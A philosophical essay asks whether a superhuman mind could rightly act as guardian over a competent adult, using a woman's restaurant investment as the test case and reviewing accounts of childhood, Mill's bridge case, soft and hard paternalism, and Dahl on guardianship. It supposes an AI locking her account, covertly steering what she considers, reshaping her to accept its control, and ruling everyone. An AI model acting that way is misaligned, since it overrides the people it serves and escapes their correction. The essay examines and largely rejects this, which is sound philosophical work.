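*The Child in the Moral Order* (Francis Schrag, 1977) describes a society, the Namuh, with two classes, the Tluda and the Dlihc. The Tluda are stronger and more intelligent, and know more about the world. They feed and protect the Dlihc of their own households. In return, the Dlihc must obey them, adopt the household's religion and stay within limits that can change from day to day. The Tluda punish them on flimsy evidence, with nothing like a fair trial. They tell a visiting explorer that the Dlihc can't choose what is best for themselves and that the punishments come from love. They also say they eventually free the Dlihc, but the explorer sees this happen only once in two months.

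The names are "human", "adult" and "child" spelled backwards. Schrag wants readers to condemn the Namuh before they recognise their own families. Robert Noggle makes the same point openly in *Special Agents*, saying that the relationship between parents and children would be oppression if anyone imposed it on adults. If parents aren't oppressors, some difference between children and adults must explain why. A superhuman mind that wants to be the woman's guardian can cite parents as a precedent only if the same difference exists between her and the mind.

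Schrag looks for a trait that could mark the boundary between children and adults, one that develops fairly suddenly, matters for running one's own life, and appears at about the age when societies release children. Most children can walk and talk by six, which is much too early. Puberty comes at a better time but has no clear bearing on whether someone needs protection from her own choices. The ability to support oneself doesn't separate the two groups either, since some child models earn enough to do so and many sick or unemployed adults don't. The most relevant trait is the ability to understand a situation and weigh what to do about it, but this develops gradually from infancy.

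Gradual change can still have a natural boundary. Night turns into day gradually, but Schrag points out that most of the change happens between four and seven in the morning. He doubts that understanding changes in a similarly concentrated way around age twenty-one. It may keep growing, so that some older people understand as much more than an average twenty-one-year-old as she understands more than a twelve-year-old.

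### The capacity account

The most common explanation for why children are wards is that they lack competence. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, calls this the "Standard View" and cites John Locke, who wrote that we are born free as we are born rational, and that age brings the exercise of both. David Archard, a modern defender, thinks denying people rights for being young would be as unjust as denying them rights for being short, and that age matters only because competence tends to come with it.

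"Lacking competence" could mean falling below a threshold or, on the comparative view, falling far enough below one's parents. Only the comparative meaning would make the woman a child relative to the mind, and it fits family life badly. A brilliant economist has no more right to run her thirty-year-old son's finances than a mother who is hopeless with money. If every adult on an island died, the six-year-olds would still need looking after, even though nobody there was more able than they were. Locke's version also uses a threshold, since he thought a child was ready for freedom once he could recognise other people's rights and his duties to them. But a clever fourteen-year-old who reasons better than his parents is a problem for both views. He is still their ward, even though he doesn't fall below them and is probably above any threshold that most adults meet.

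In *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, Godwin (2020) objects to the capacity account with cases in which a child and an adult reason equally well. In one, a doctor sees two patients, aged 12 and 42, with the same foot infection. Each has a 50 per cent chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99 per cent chance with amputation. Both understand this and would rather take the risk than lose the foot. The doctor thinks they are both choosing badly but accepts only the adult's decision. The doctor can't tell the child that the adult reasoned better, because both patients gave the same reasons. The adult may have many abilities that the child lacks, but they haven't led to a better choice here.

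In another case, two adults, Abby and Betsy, and two children, Cathy and Dorothy, have the same unhealthy diet. Betsy and Dorothy would change it after reading a web page, but Abby and Cathy would change it only under mild coercion. If ability determines who may be coerced, anyone who may coerce Cathy may also coerce Abby. Most people would decide by age instead.

Godwin accepts that ability explains why paternalism is justified less often towards adults, who more often manage without it. But she objects that ability can't explain why the same failing should justify overruling a child but not an adult. She also raises a version of Wikler's question about why the gifted may not overrule average adults.

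Godwin asks a defender who appeals to a threshold why it falls where it does. Children meet the obvious candidates too early. In an experiment she cites, 97 per cent of five-year-olds could choose the things they would need in an imagined future, and children are conscious and have a language even younger. A threshold this low would protect the woman from the mind, but it would also free most schoolchildren from their parents' authority. One high enough to keep twelve-year-olds under that authority would also make many adults wards.

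Godwin argues that we often know more about a person than her age, and still treat adults and children differently. This answers the defence that age is only a rough guide to ability, which we use because we can't test everybody. The defence would be even weaker for a superhuman mind that could measure everyone's judgement in a moment. If it went by ability, it would have to release some twelve-year-olds from wardship and take charge of some fifty-year-olds.

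Schrag has a more basic doubt about thresholds. If freedom is absolute only above a certain level of experience, the reason must be that people below that level are too likely to make disastrous choices. In that case, a more complex civilisation could leave most adults below the threshold, as Wikler also argued two years later.

Schrag still recommends keeping a firm boundary between children and adults, although he thinks the facts of human development don't support one. He admits that some readers may call this a "noble lie", but says we would all believe it for our own good. He argues that benevolent guardians for adults would be almost impossible to find. Parents usually feel a natural sympathy for their children, and without it he expects guardianship of adults to turn into exploitation. This is a good reason to distrust most people who offer to run other adults' lives. But it doesn't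 apply to the woman in the savings example, because the mind there really is benevolent. That mind also has no need to believe a useful falsehood about human development.

Godwin suggests that the main harm of paternalism is the anguish and humiliation of being coerced, which children feel too. The woman would feel this whether a clever neighbour or a superhuman mind locked her account, so the gap in ability doesn't remove the objection. But if humiliation is only a harm to be weighed, a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and a mind that steered her without her noticing wouldn't humiliate her at all.

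### A stage of life

Cormier and Rossi (2022) point out that "childhood" can mean the state of being a child or a period of life. On the capacity account, the state makes someone a ward. Franklin-Hall thinks that, for adolescents, the period matters in itself. He accepts that young children lack some of the abilities an agent needs, but most adolescents have them. Still, he thinks a mother may be stricter with her sixteen-year-old than with her twenty-two-year-old, even if she admits that the younger one is more mature.

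He arrives at this view through a conflict in liberal thought. Liberals set a low standard for independence because they want nearly every adult to qualify. But they have ambitious aims for education, which is supposed to produce people who can think critically, keep their promises and understand those who disagree with them. Adolescents can meet that standard long before their education is finished, and if parents and schools had to give up their authority at that point, many of these aims would fail. But raising the standard for everyone would disqualify many adults.

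Franklin-Hall's solution is to judge respect for autonomy over a whole life. He argues that the most important thing is for people to be able to decide what kind of life to lead, including what work to do, whom to live with and which values to follow. He calls this *life authorship*. Restricting a sixteen-year-old for two more years delays her control over these decisions but doesn't take it away, as long as everyone knows that the restrictions will end automatically. She also hasn't yet built a life that the restrictions would interrupt.

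This reasoning limits what parents may do. Franklin-Hall thinks they may stop a promising athlete from leaving school, because plenty of good lives remain open to her. But they may not force her to continue a pregnancy, because that could leave her without an adequate range of choices. He also thinks an adolescent with only a few years to live should get adult rights sooner than her classmates, since she isn't at the beginning of her life.

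On this account, the woman with the restaurant plan is not in a child's position, however large the gap in ability between her and a superhuman mind. She is fifty, and her savings and friendships belong to a life she has already made. Franklin-Hall says that knowing better may be enough to justify overruling an adolescent, but not an adult. He also refuses to treat an adult with a cognitive impairment as a teenager because of her "mental age". A superhuman mind therefore couldn't justify treating the woman as a child on the grounds that her mental age was six on its own scale.

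Franklin-Hall allows that for "a race of Methuselahs" the apprenticeship might last one or two hundred years. Suppose a superhuman mind found a way for people to live to a thousand. Someone born after the discovery might still be a ward at fifty, and a minority of 150 years would be a smaller share of her life than eighteen years is of ours. The woman's own case would be different, because a guardian would be interrupting an adult life she has already led for thirty years. Even the Methuselahs would have to come of age while most of their lives were still ahead of them.

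Franklin-Hall's argument also depends on how people see the restrictions. He thinks adolescents may resent them but generally don't find them demeaning, because they regard youth as a preparation for independence. Godwin disagrees, noting that children often say they don't want to be treated like children, and that adults tend to laugh off the children's embarrassment. If she is right, the moratorium is less harmless than Franklin-Hall supposes. That would be a reason to loosen the restrictions on adolescents, but it wouldn't justify placing more restrictions on adults.

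Adults still need a minimum of competence on Franklin-Hall's account. He doesn't define that minimum, so his account doesn't rule out raising it, as happens in Wikler's city. The account explains why adults and adolescents can face different standards, but the adult standard needs a separate defence.

### A will of one's own

Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, describes treating someone like a child as treating her as if her life were "not quite her own to lead". Her later article *Childhood and Personhood* distinguishes two explanations of why adults may treat children this way. The *proficiency argument* is that children choose badly. The *attributability argument*, which she prefers, is that children can't yet make choices that are fully their own.

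Schapiro rejects the proficiency argument because of an objection from Howard Cohen, who wants children to have the same rights as adults. Adults who don't understand the law hire lawyers, and nobody thinks the lawyers may then give them orders. Cohen argues that children who choose badly should likewise have advisers. Schapiro agrees that being better at deliberating gives nobody a right to impose unwanted help, just as sighted people have no right to impose it on blind people. If this is correct, a superhuman mind may offer the woman its forecast, but its greater skill at deliberating doesn't give it the right to lock her account.

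So Schapiro needs a different reason for overruling children. She compares childhood with severe depression. Suppose a depressed friend is about to resign from a job she normally finds satisfying. You might be justified in tricking her into going somewhere else that morning because the depression has taken over and the decision isn't really hers, not simply because resigning is unwise. Schapiro says that a depressed person is no longer herself, and that a child's decisions likewise aren't really her own because she is not yet herself.

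The explanation draws on Kant. An animal acts on instinct and can't question it. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act, but an infant can't do this, and a child learns to do it only gradually. Until she has her own principles for settling such questions, she *produces* her actions without fully *authoring* them, in Schapiro's distinction. Her beliefs and desires cause what she does, but she can't yet claim it as an exercise of her own authority.

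On this account, children are wards because of something they lack absolutely, not just in comparison with others. The woman has had a life in which to form her own values, and she has considered the forecast in light of them. The mind's superiority doesn't make her choice any less her own.

But critics doubt that the account separates children from adults. Godwin argues that a strict standard would exclude nearly everyone. She cites a twenty-year study in which fewer than 10 per cent of participants ever came to base their moral judgements on principles beyond the existing rules. Ordinary adults also make many decisions by instinct. A lax standard would include all but the youngest children. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, adds that adults, like teenagers, can still be in search of themselves, and gives the example of a technology executive having a midlife crisis.

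A superhuman mind could exploit this problem. It might say that human adults have gone only part of the way from instinct to self-government, so a fifty-year-old, like a child, is not yet herself. Godwin reports that Schapiro designed her model of childhood to make sense of the paternalistic attitude adults already have. A mind that felt protective of us could design a similar model of humanity, but it would still have to show that our choices are not our own, which its protective feelings wouldn't prove.

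Even then it wouldn't gain a right to govern the woman permanently. Schapiro argues that adult rule is no better for a child than rule by instinct unless adults make it better. They must protect the child's interests, help her become able to govern herself and, as far as possible, give principled justifications for their restrictions. She says benevolent rule falls short if it is tyrannical or keeps the child infantile. Locking the woman's account for life would not help her govern herself.

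The mind might instead offer to train or enhance her, and promise to return the account afterwards. Schapiro considers a principle that would allow this, that we may interfere with people to develop their power of choice. She rejects it because it would let some adults take charge of improving others. As long as the woman counts as an adult, she may turn the offer down.

### Acting as someone's parent

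Schroeder thinks an adult's authority over a child depends on their relationship rather than on something about the child. If it depended only on the child, any adult would be entitled to send any child to bed. He says wrongful paternalism means treating someone as if you were her parent when you aren't. This explains why a stranger may do less than a grandparent, and a grandparent less than a parent, though the child's abilities are the same. Philosophers who start from the child's abilities can say that parents delegate their authority, but Schroeder points out that grandparents sometimes act against the parents' wishes and still seem entitled to.

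Schroeder describes parenthood as a "committed, forward-looking" relationship of influence, in which parents expect and commit to shaping their child for many years. He agrees with Schapiro that paternalism is wrong when it interferes with autonomy. But because parents help form the person their child becomes, they can help determine which choices will turn out to be the child's own. For example, when his seven-year-old daughter asked him to help her write a book, he used pressure and later bedtimes to keep her at it after the idea would otherwise have faded. Eventually she was the one pressing him to continue.

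Schroeder calls this kind of interference a bet. Earl Woods started his son Tiger on golf before the age of two and pushed him hard. If Tiger grew into someone who sees those years as his own achievement, his father may not have violated his autonomy. A thousand other fathers may have done the same and lost the bet because their children never came to see those years that way.

Under the account, a superhuman mind's ability gives it no authority over a stranger. A genius may not walk into a neighbour's house and put the children to bed, and a mind that the woman met last week may not take over her savings.

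But Schroeder's account is also the one that would most easily let a superhuman mind become an adult's guardian. He allows some paternalism between spouses, siblings and very close friends, within the areas where they can expect to influence each other. A mind that had advised the woman every day since she was a girl, and had committed itself to doing so for the rest of her life, might satisfy his conditions better than her husband does. Schroeder hopes to keep the state from acting as a parent by adding that it does not, or should not, have such a relationship with each citizen, but a superhuman mind might be able to have one with every citizen at once.

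The mind could also win the bet too easily. If it could lock the woman's account and then shape her into someone who was glad of it, the interference might count as having served her autonomy. The more easily a guardian can remake people, the more it can justify in this way. Schroeder recognises that parental influence can be objectionable on other grounds, as when parents raise children to be content with a low place in a racial or class hierarchy. The same objection would apply to a mind that made people content to be its wards, but the objection doesn't follow from his account of the relationship. A defender of the account could require that influence between adults run both ways. The woman and her husband have shaped each other, but she may be unable to influence the mind.

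### Guardianship that ends

Parents normally expect their authority to end. In *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, Gheaus (2015) says that Schapiro sees childhood as a lower stage that normal individuals leave behind. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* describes the child in it as an immature specimen of a human being, with the potential to become a mature one. An adult is already a mature specimen and won't normally grow into a superhuman mind, just as Terrill says that mere persons don't normally grow into post-persons.

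How much this matters depends on the account. Franklin-Hall's argument fails if the restrictions never end, because they would then take away control over a life instead of delaying it. Schapiro requires guardians to work towards the child's self-government. For Schroeder, parents lose authority as their influence fades, and the mind's influence might never fade. But on the capacity account, a person who never becomes competent can remain a ward for life, as some adults with severe cognitive impairments do. A defender of the mind could therefore compare the woman with those adults instead of with children. This would help only if those adults were wards because of the gap between them and their guardians, rather than because of what they are unable to do.

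Making the guardianship temporary wouldn't be enough to justify it either. The table shows whether each account would allow three versions of guardianship, assuming the standard of competence or self-government stays at a level ordinary adults meet.

| Why children are wards | A mind she has just met takes permanent control of her savings | It takes control for five years to teach her about investing | A mind that has advised her since childhood takes permanent control |
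|---|---|---|---|
| Competence below a fixed level | No | No | No |
| A wide gap in competence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stage of life | No | No, her adult life is under way | No |
| No settled will of her own | No | No, she may refuse the lessons | No |
| Special relationship | No | No, it has no such relationship with her | Possibly |

Only the gap in competence supports a general right of superhuman minds to overrule adults, and that gap poorly explains why parents may overrule children. The special relationship between parent and child supports such a right for a particular mind at most, and mainly because the relationship lets a guardian shape the person who will later judge the guardian.

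The other accounts are compatible, because they can apply at different ages. A toddler who runs into the road has neither the competence nor the settled will to make that choice her own. A capable sixteen-year-old may have both, but her parents can still say that she is at the beginning of her life. The capacity account runs into trouble with adolescents largely because philosophers expect one explanation to cover every age up to adulthood. Using different explanations for different ages avoids much of that trouble, and it lets the threshold for adults stay low without freeing every twelve-year-old. A superhuman mind couldn't use either explanation against the woman, who understands her choice and is well into a life of her own.

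## Overruling a competent adult when one knows better

A mind that can't treat the woman as a child can still argue that it knows more than she does. People accept that argument between adults in at least one kind of case. The standard example comes from the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill says a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

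Mill adds that if the bridge is only risky, nobody except the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not hold him back. Mill makes exceptions if the man is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Under this restriction, a superhuman mind couldn't justify overruling the woman just because its forecasts are close to certain. Certainty matters in the man's case because it shows that he is making a mistake, since nobody who wants to reach the far bank wants to step onto a bridge that is sure to collapse. The woman already knows that the restaurant will almost surely fail, and she wants to try anyway. Even a certain forecast of failure wouldn't reveal any mistake in her thinking.

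It is less clear why only the man can judge his reason for crossing. Mill may have meant that nobody else can find out how much crossing matters to him. A superhuman mind may be an exception, since it might know better than the woman does how much she cares about trying. Or Mill may have meant that the judgement is the man's to make, so nobody else gains the right to make it by knowing him well. Mill's rule protects the woman only on this second reading.

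The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism varies Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. In its version, the man speaks only Japanese and can't understand a shouted warning. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he does know and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him.

### How soft paternalism could spread

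Everyone acts in partial ignorance. Suppose A may stop B whenever A knows a fact relevant to B's choice that B doesn't know. Between neighbours, this rule would apply occasionally. If A were a superhuman mind, the rule would let it interfere with nearly everything B did, from ordering lunch to getting married, and every interference would count as soft paternalism.

According to Arneson's essay *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg protects only choices that are "sufficiently voluntary". Voluntariness, like competence, therefore has a threshold that somebody could raise. If meeting it required knowing most of what a superhuman mind knows, no human choice would be voluntary enough to be protected.

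Someone could block this expansion by denying that ignorance makes a choice any less one's own. *Informed Consent Autonomy False Beliefs and Ignorance* takes this position, rejecting the common claim that false beliefs or ignorance compromise a person's autonomy. Stopping the man at the bridge would then need a different justification, but Mill's own would work, since it appeals to what the man wants.

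A less drastic limit is to require a warning before force whenever there is time for one. A superhuman mind would usually have time, because it could reach the woman before she finished signing her name. It would therefore have less excuse than a human friend for using force, even though it would have far more to warn her about.

Warnings can become a burden. Mill lets the state require a label on poison because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. But he opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would always be expensive and would sometimes make the poison impossible to get. Requiring an investor to hear every relevant fact before investing would impose a similar burden. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, takes a related point from George Tsai, that someone who floods a person with good reasons and subtly presses her to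 decide quickly can keep her from thinking for herself.

Some people would rather not learn whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease, and the woman might likewise tell the mind not to share its forecast of her marriage. So perhaps her ignorance should count only when she would want someone to remedy it. She would want to know that her friend had forged the restaurant's accounts, but might not care about a forty-page analysis of local rents. This standard excludes most of what the mind knows. But the mind may be tempted to decide for her what she would want to know, so it should guess only when it can't ask her.

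Jason Hanna, who defends paternalism in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), raises a problem for soft paternalists about people who are to blame for their own ignorance. Suppose a man is at risk of drowning because he couldn't be bothered to read a warning sign. If his ignorance makes his choice involuntary, others may apparently stop anyone who skips the small print. If it doesn't, they must let him drown because of a moment's laziness. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews counts Hanna's arguments against the distinction between hard and soft paternalism among the book's main achievements. But a soft paternalist can fairly reply here that, in ignoring the sign, the man didn't decide to risk his life, and that he would presumably still want someone to shout a warning.

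The remaining limit depends on whether the person is ignorant of the facts or disagrees about ends. In the encyclopedia's example, people may restrain a man who tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground. On the view it calls *weak* paternalism, they may not restrain him if he jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. The woman's case is like the second one, since she and the mind agree about what will happen to her money.

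The mind might answer that her love of trying rests on another factual mistake, such as believing that failure will feel noble when it will feel humiliating. It can tell her that too. It can also tell her that she has misjudged what her own values imply, which would be a mistake by what Ben-Moshe calls an internal standard. If she considers all this and still wants to invest, the remaining disagreement is about ends.

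### Facts that nobody can explain to her

The Japanese speaker can go on his way as soon as someone finds an interpreter. But a superhuman mind might know things that no interpreter could explain to a human. If it is allowed to hold the woman back until she understands, it might hold her back forever.

Often the reasoning would be the only thing the mind couldn't explain. It might predict the restaurant's failure from ten thousand variables that no human could follow together, but it could still tell her how likely failure is and how often its forecasts have been right. Patients routinely make decisions on this basis when they accept a surgeon's estimate of the risk without understanding the physiology behind it.

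She might not believe the forecast. If a delusion prevented her from believing it, clinicians could say that she lacked appreciation and so wasn't competent. But competent people often doubt good advice, sometimes for bad reasons. If advisers could overrule anyone who didn't believe them, people could no longer reject advice because they doubted it.

The case would be harder if the mind couldn't describe the outcome either. Suppose the investment would harm her in a way humans have no concept for. If the harm matters by her own values, the mind should at least be able to tell her how much, for instance that she would give up her sight to avoid it. If the mind can't connect the harm to anything she cares about, preventing it looks very much like imposing the mind's own ends on her.

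Some harms may still be impossible to convey to her beforehand, even though she would care about them terribly once they happened. The mind would then be in the position of the bystander at the bridge, and soft paternalism might justify holding her back. But she could say in advance whether she wanted the mind to protect her from dangers that nobody can describe, and it should follow her answer.

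### When the guardian is right about her

Once the woman has heard and understood the warning, stopping her is hard paternalism. Several philosophers think it is wrong because of how the paternalist treats her will. Cholbi discusses Seana Shiffrin's objection that paternalists try to take over another person's agency and guide her by their own judgement. Jonathan Quong emphasises the paternalist's negative judgement of someone's practical reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions. Acting on that judgement treats her as an inferior.

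A superhuman mind could try to avoid Quong's objection by saying that the adult it overrules reasons as well as any human could, but that it reasons better still. By human standards, it would then have made no negative judgement about her. Cholbi's version is harder to avoid, because he requires only that the paternalist consider himself more competent than the other person in the matter at hand. On his account, a competent investor can be paternalistic towards a beginner, and an expert towards both.

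It is also doubtful that a true judgement can be an insult. A teacher who correctly thinks a student is weak at algebra hasn't wronged him. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues against Quong that a state doesn't deny or diminish a citizen's moral status when it acts on a justified negative judgement about her reasoning or will. It also argues that general laws carry less risk of stigma than paternalism between individuals, and avoid a troubling dynamic between the two people. A mind that studied one woman closely and then locked her account would lose those advantages.

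David Enoch concludes that the wrong lies in acting on the judgement that you know better. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) reports his example, taken from Quong, in which a friend asks for a loan and you are sure, probably rightly, that he will spend it on something bad for him, such as drugs. There is nothing wrong with believing this, but Enoch thinks the friend's autonomy gives you an exclusionary reason not to act on the fact that refusing would be good for him.

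Daniel Groll reaches a similar view through a medical case. A doctor treats her patient's refusal of an operation as one factor in deciding what would be best for him. The patient might be annoyed even if she decided not to operate, because his refusal should have settled the matter. A superhuman mind could make the same mistake with the woman if it left her account unlocked only because it calculated that locking it would upset her too much to be worth it.

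These accounts still apply when the mind's judgement is correct. Van Oosterum objects that they are too strong. An exclusionary reason isn't weighed against the reasons it excludes, so even an enormous benefit to someone could never justify overruling them. Van Oosterum adapts a case of Arneson's about Tom, a young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, such as somebody else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Tom is competent, isn't mentally ill and knows that he will probably change his mind, but he refuses to listen to his friends. Van Oosterum thinks it is permissible for his friends to stop him, and most readers will probably agree.

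He would rather weigh the reasons for and against interfering directly. In simple form, let *B* be the benefit of interfering if the guardian is right, *p* the chance that he is right, and *W* the weight of the person's objection. Interference is justified when

*p* × *B* > *W*.

Suppose *B* is 100 and *W* is 80. If the woman's brother is right about such things 60 per cent of the time, his figure is 60, which is below *W*, so he must leave her alone. The mind is right 99 per cent of the time, so its figure is 99 and it may lock her account. The weighing approach saves Tom, but it also makes the woman's control of her money depend on how accurate the forecasters around her are.

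A defender of exclusion could find in Mill a reason to stop Tom that doesn't apply to the woman. Mill argues that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because by signing it the man gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. Tom would likewise give up every later choice because of a mood he expects to pass. The woman may lose her savings, but she will be as free to run her life at fifty-five as she was at fifty.

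Applied strictly, this reason would also let others overrule a dying patient who refuses treatment after long thought, a result many liberals would reject. Van Oosterum thinks exempting suicide from the exclusion is ad hoc and commits its defenders to a general prohibition. The defenders could reply that Tom's friends need only make him wait, which is a small imposition on someone who expects to change his mind.

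### Cholbi's three powers

Cholbi agrees that benefits can sometimes justify paternalism, but he thinks *W* depends on which part of a person's agency the paternalist interferes with. He distinguishes three powers. *Recognition* is the ability to see something as worth considering, *discrimination* is the ability to choose among the options one recognises, and *satisfaction* is the ability to carry out the choice.

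His example is a recovered alcoholic who deceives her adult son to keep him from drinking. The table compares her options with what a superhuman mind might do to her.

| Power | The mother | The superhuman mind |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Keeps alcohol and its appeal out of his sight, so that drinking never occurs to him | Arranges matters so that her friend never mentions the restaurant |
| Discrimination | Exaggerates the dangers of drinking | Exaggerates the risks of running a restaurant |
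| Satisfaction | Hides a heavy drinker's invitation after he has decided not to drink | Hides an investment offer after she has decided to keep her savings safe |

For any given end, Cholbi considers interference with recognition the most serious and interference with satisfaction the least. When the mother hides the invitation, she shares her son's aim and doubts only that he will stick to it. When she exaggerates the dangers, she helps determine what he aims at. When she keeps alcohol out of his sight, she determines what he can consider. In this last case, she takes over more of his identity as someone who makes choices, and shows more distrust of him, than in the other two. Cholbi concludes that a conscientious paternalist would achieve the end by interfering with the least fundamental power possible.

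This ranking is useful here because a mind with great foresight could make coercion unnecessary. If the friend never mentioned the restaurant, the woman would feel no frustration and have nothing to complain about. On Cholbi's account this is the gravest form of paternalism, though it might be the gentlest option on an account based on coercion or humiliation.

Locking her account is harder to classify. It stops her from carrying out a choice, and Cholbi counts tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert as interference with satisfaction. But he also says that hard paternalism interferes with discrimination, because it overrides an end that someone has rationally chosen. Unlike the mother who hides the invitation, the mind doesn't share the aim of the person it interferes with, so the more serious classification, interference with discrimination, seems right.

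Cholbi also asks why anyone should respect powers that really are faulty. He answers that they are powers to get things right, which by their nature can be used badly. Respecting them only when they work perfectly would be what Isaiah Berlin called a "monstrous impersonation" of respect. Cholbi draws on Carter's idea of opacity respect, and likens the duty to disregard evidence of poor reasoning to a judge's duty to set aside hearsay.

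He adds that deference requires strong evidence to show that someone's agency is faulty. That requirement gives little protection against a superhuman mind, which could meet almost any standard of evidence. The woman has to rely on the duty to disregard such evidence, but on Cholbi's account a large enough benefit overrides that duty.

### Parry's right over one's own good

Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that paternalism can be wrong even when it insults no one. According to LSE's 2026 announcement of his paper *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)*, competent people have a right to control how others use their bodies and property, and a similar right to control how others use their *good*. On this view, someone who benefits them "without adequately consulting [their] will" trespasses on something that is theirs to control.

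Parry (2024) argues in the abstract of a talk, *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, that once a person has rejected a benefit, others may not appeal to it to justify their actions. A brilliant gardener's skill is no defence if he climbs over a fence and improves a neighbour's roses against the neighbour's wishes. Likewise, a superhuman mind could be right that a woman would be better off with her account locked, but if she has rejected that benefit, the mind can't use it to justify locking the account.

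The gap in ability makes no difference to this argument, since a person can own a garden without being the best gardener. The 2026 wording also seems broader than the talk's, which concerned benefits that people reject. A mind that quietly kept the restaurant from coming up would give her nothing to reject, but it would still have failed to consult her.

Van Oosterum, writing about an earlier manuscript of Parry's, asks how a reason can belong to anybody. The fact that an operation would help a patient is a reason *about* her, but it isn't obviously *hers* in the way her house is. He also thinks Parry's view can't permit anyone to stop Tom. Wronging someone is sometimes justified, as when a man breaks a promise to a friend to help the victim of a car accident. But only the benefit to Tom could justify stopping him paternalistically, and his refusal means it can't be used as a justification.

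Parry suggested to van Oosterum that his own view could be read differently, so that acting for someone's good against her will wrongs her, but her good still counts as a reason to do it. On this reading, Tom's friends could save him but would owe him an apology. The mind could also weigh the woman's benefit against the wrong of overruling her. The right would still cover only competent people, so Parry must defend the competence threshold as much as anyone else.

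### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that competent adults may be coerced for their own good. She says people don't reason very well, and autonomy isn't valuable enough to make up for what they lose when left to their own choices. She also disputes that leaving people alone respects them. In her view, letting someone ruin herself irreparably shows less regard for human value than defenders of this approach think, and it comes close to saying that those who fail deserve to fail.

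A human paternalist who relies on Conly's argument has to explain why officials, who are human too, would reason better than the people they coerce. A superhuman mind doesn't have this problem, so the argument threatens the woman more directly than any other in this debate, and she can't answer it by pointing out that guardians make mistakes.

But the argument from bad reasoning fits some choices better than others. If a man wants to live to see his grandchildren and smokes because he underestimates the danger, coercion may help him get what he wants. The woman knows the odds and cares more about trying than about keeping her savings, so she hasn't made that kind of error. To justify locking her account, a follower of Conly would have to say that her priorities are mistaken, or that the loss is so severe that they no longer matter. Many people who accept seat-belt laws would reject both claims.

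Conly's charge of inhumanity is still serious, but someone who respects the woman's decision has no reason to abandon her afterwards. If the restaurant fails, the mind can help her find work, deal with her creditors and save again, even though it never had the right to stop her.

### Agreeing in advance

AI researchers have begun to face the same problem when designing systems. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, call for AI that actively supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They warn that without respect for different ideas of a good life, this project risks "morphing into paternalism". Their remedy is to let users authorise a system to bring the users' immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals, rather than have the system define or enforce those goals.

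A woman could ask a superhuman mind to freeze her account whenever she tries to move more than half her savings within a day of a quarrel. This kind of consent fits the accounts of Cholbi and Parry. Cholbi says that an intervention is not paternalistic if the person has consented to it, even if the helper still thinks his own judgement is better, because she has supplied the judgement herself.

She might also want to hand over all her financial decisions permanently. Mill would presumably object, because she would be giving up future liberty, as in the slavery contract, though only in one part of her life. Dworkin notes that Mill trusted people's judgement less when they made irrevocable decisions about what would be best for them in the distant future. On this reasoning, the mind may hold her to the one-day freeze while she is angry. If she calmly asks a month later to cancel the whole arrangement,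 it should give her back control of the account, even if it predicts that she will invest in the restaurant the next morning.

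## Whether superior knowledge gives a right to rule

A superhuman mind that is not allowed to lock one woman's account might still offer to look after everybody. It would have standing power to review every adult's savings, work and medical care, and would also make the laws. Plato described rulers of roughly this kind in the *Republic* and called them Guardians, so political theorists call the proposal *guardianship*.

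### Dahl's case for guardians, and his replies

The American political scientist Robert Dahl considered guardianship the main rival to democracy and stated the case for it fairly. In *On Democracy* (1998), he imagines a small group of citizens who agree that everyone's good counts equally. They claim only to know better than most people how to achieve it, and they ask for exclusive control of the government. They can point out that people trust pilots and surgeons with their lives, that parents decide for children, and that most adults regret some of their own decisions. Proving that the woman and the mind have equal moral status wouldn't answer this argument, because the would-be guardians already accept equality.

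Dahl replies that taking expert advice is different from giving up the final say. A patient can follow her doctor's recommendations without letting the doctor decide whether she has an operation. Unlike a doctor, a government can also imprison people who disobey its decisions.

Dahl also doubts that anyone knows enough to be a guardian. Governing involves trade-offs, such as whether to preserve a wilderness if miners would lose their jobs, and people who agree about the ends are often unsure of the means. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture on nuclear weapons, Dahl (1985) proposes that anyone who claims to have mastered the whole science of government should explain their policies in a dozen fields and let experts in each examine them. He expects every human candidate to fail this test. He also thinks that even guardians who had the knowledge would abuse their position because, as Lord Acton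 said, power tends to corrupt.

These replies are about human beings. A superhuman mind could pass the test, and the one in the savings example is assumed to be benevolent. Dahl concludes that no group of adults is so much better qualified to rule than the rest that it should have the final say. Because this conclusion rests on a comparison, a mind that really was that much better qualified would be an exception.

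Some of Dahl's other points don't depend on human limits. Suppose one defence policy has a good chance of preventing nuclear war forever, but would leave almost no survivors if it failed. Another is more likely to fail, but its failure would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl says this choice has no expert answer. A superhuman mind could supply exact probabilities, but it would still need an attitude to risk, and it isn't obvious why its attitude should count for more than the attitudes of the people who might die.

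Dahl also argues that even under ideal guardianship, only the guardians are free to take part in making the laws they live under, while in an ideal democracy everyone is. He adds that people become morally responsible by governing themselves, which includes making mistakes. Under guardianship, the people give up power permanently instead of delegating it, so their only remedy is revolution. A revolution against human guardians might succeed, but one against a superhuman mind would probably be hopeless, so this objection gets stronger as the guardian becomes more capable.

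Someone who cares mostly about results could accept all these drawbacks and still prefer guardians who made much better laws. Whether better laws would give them a right to rule depends on where authority comes from.

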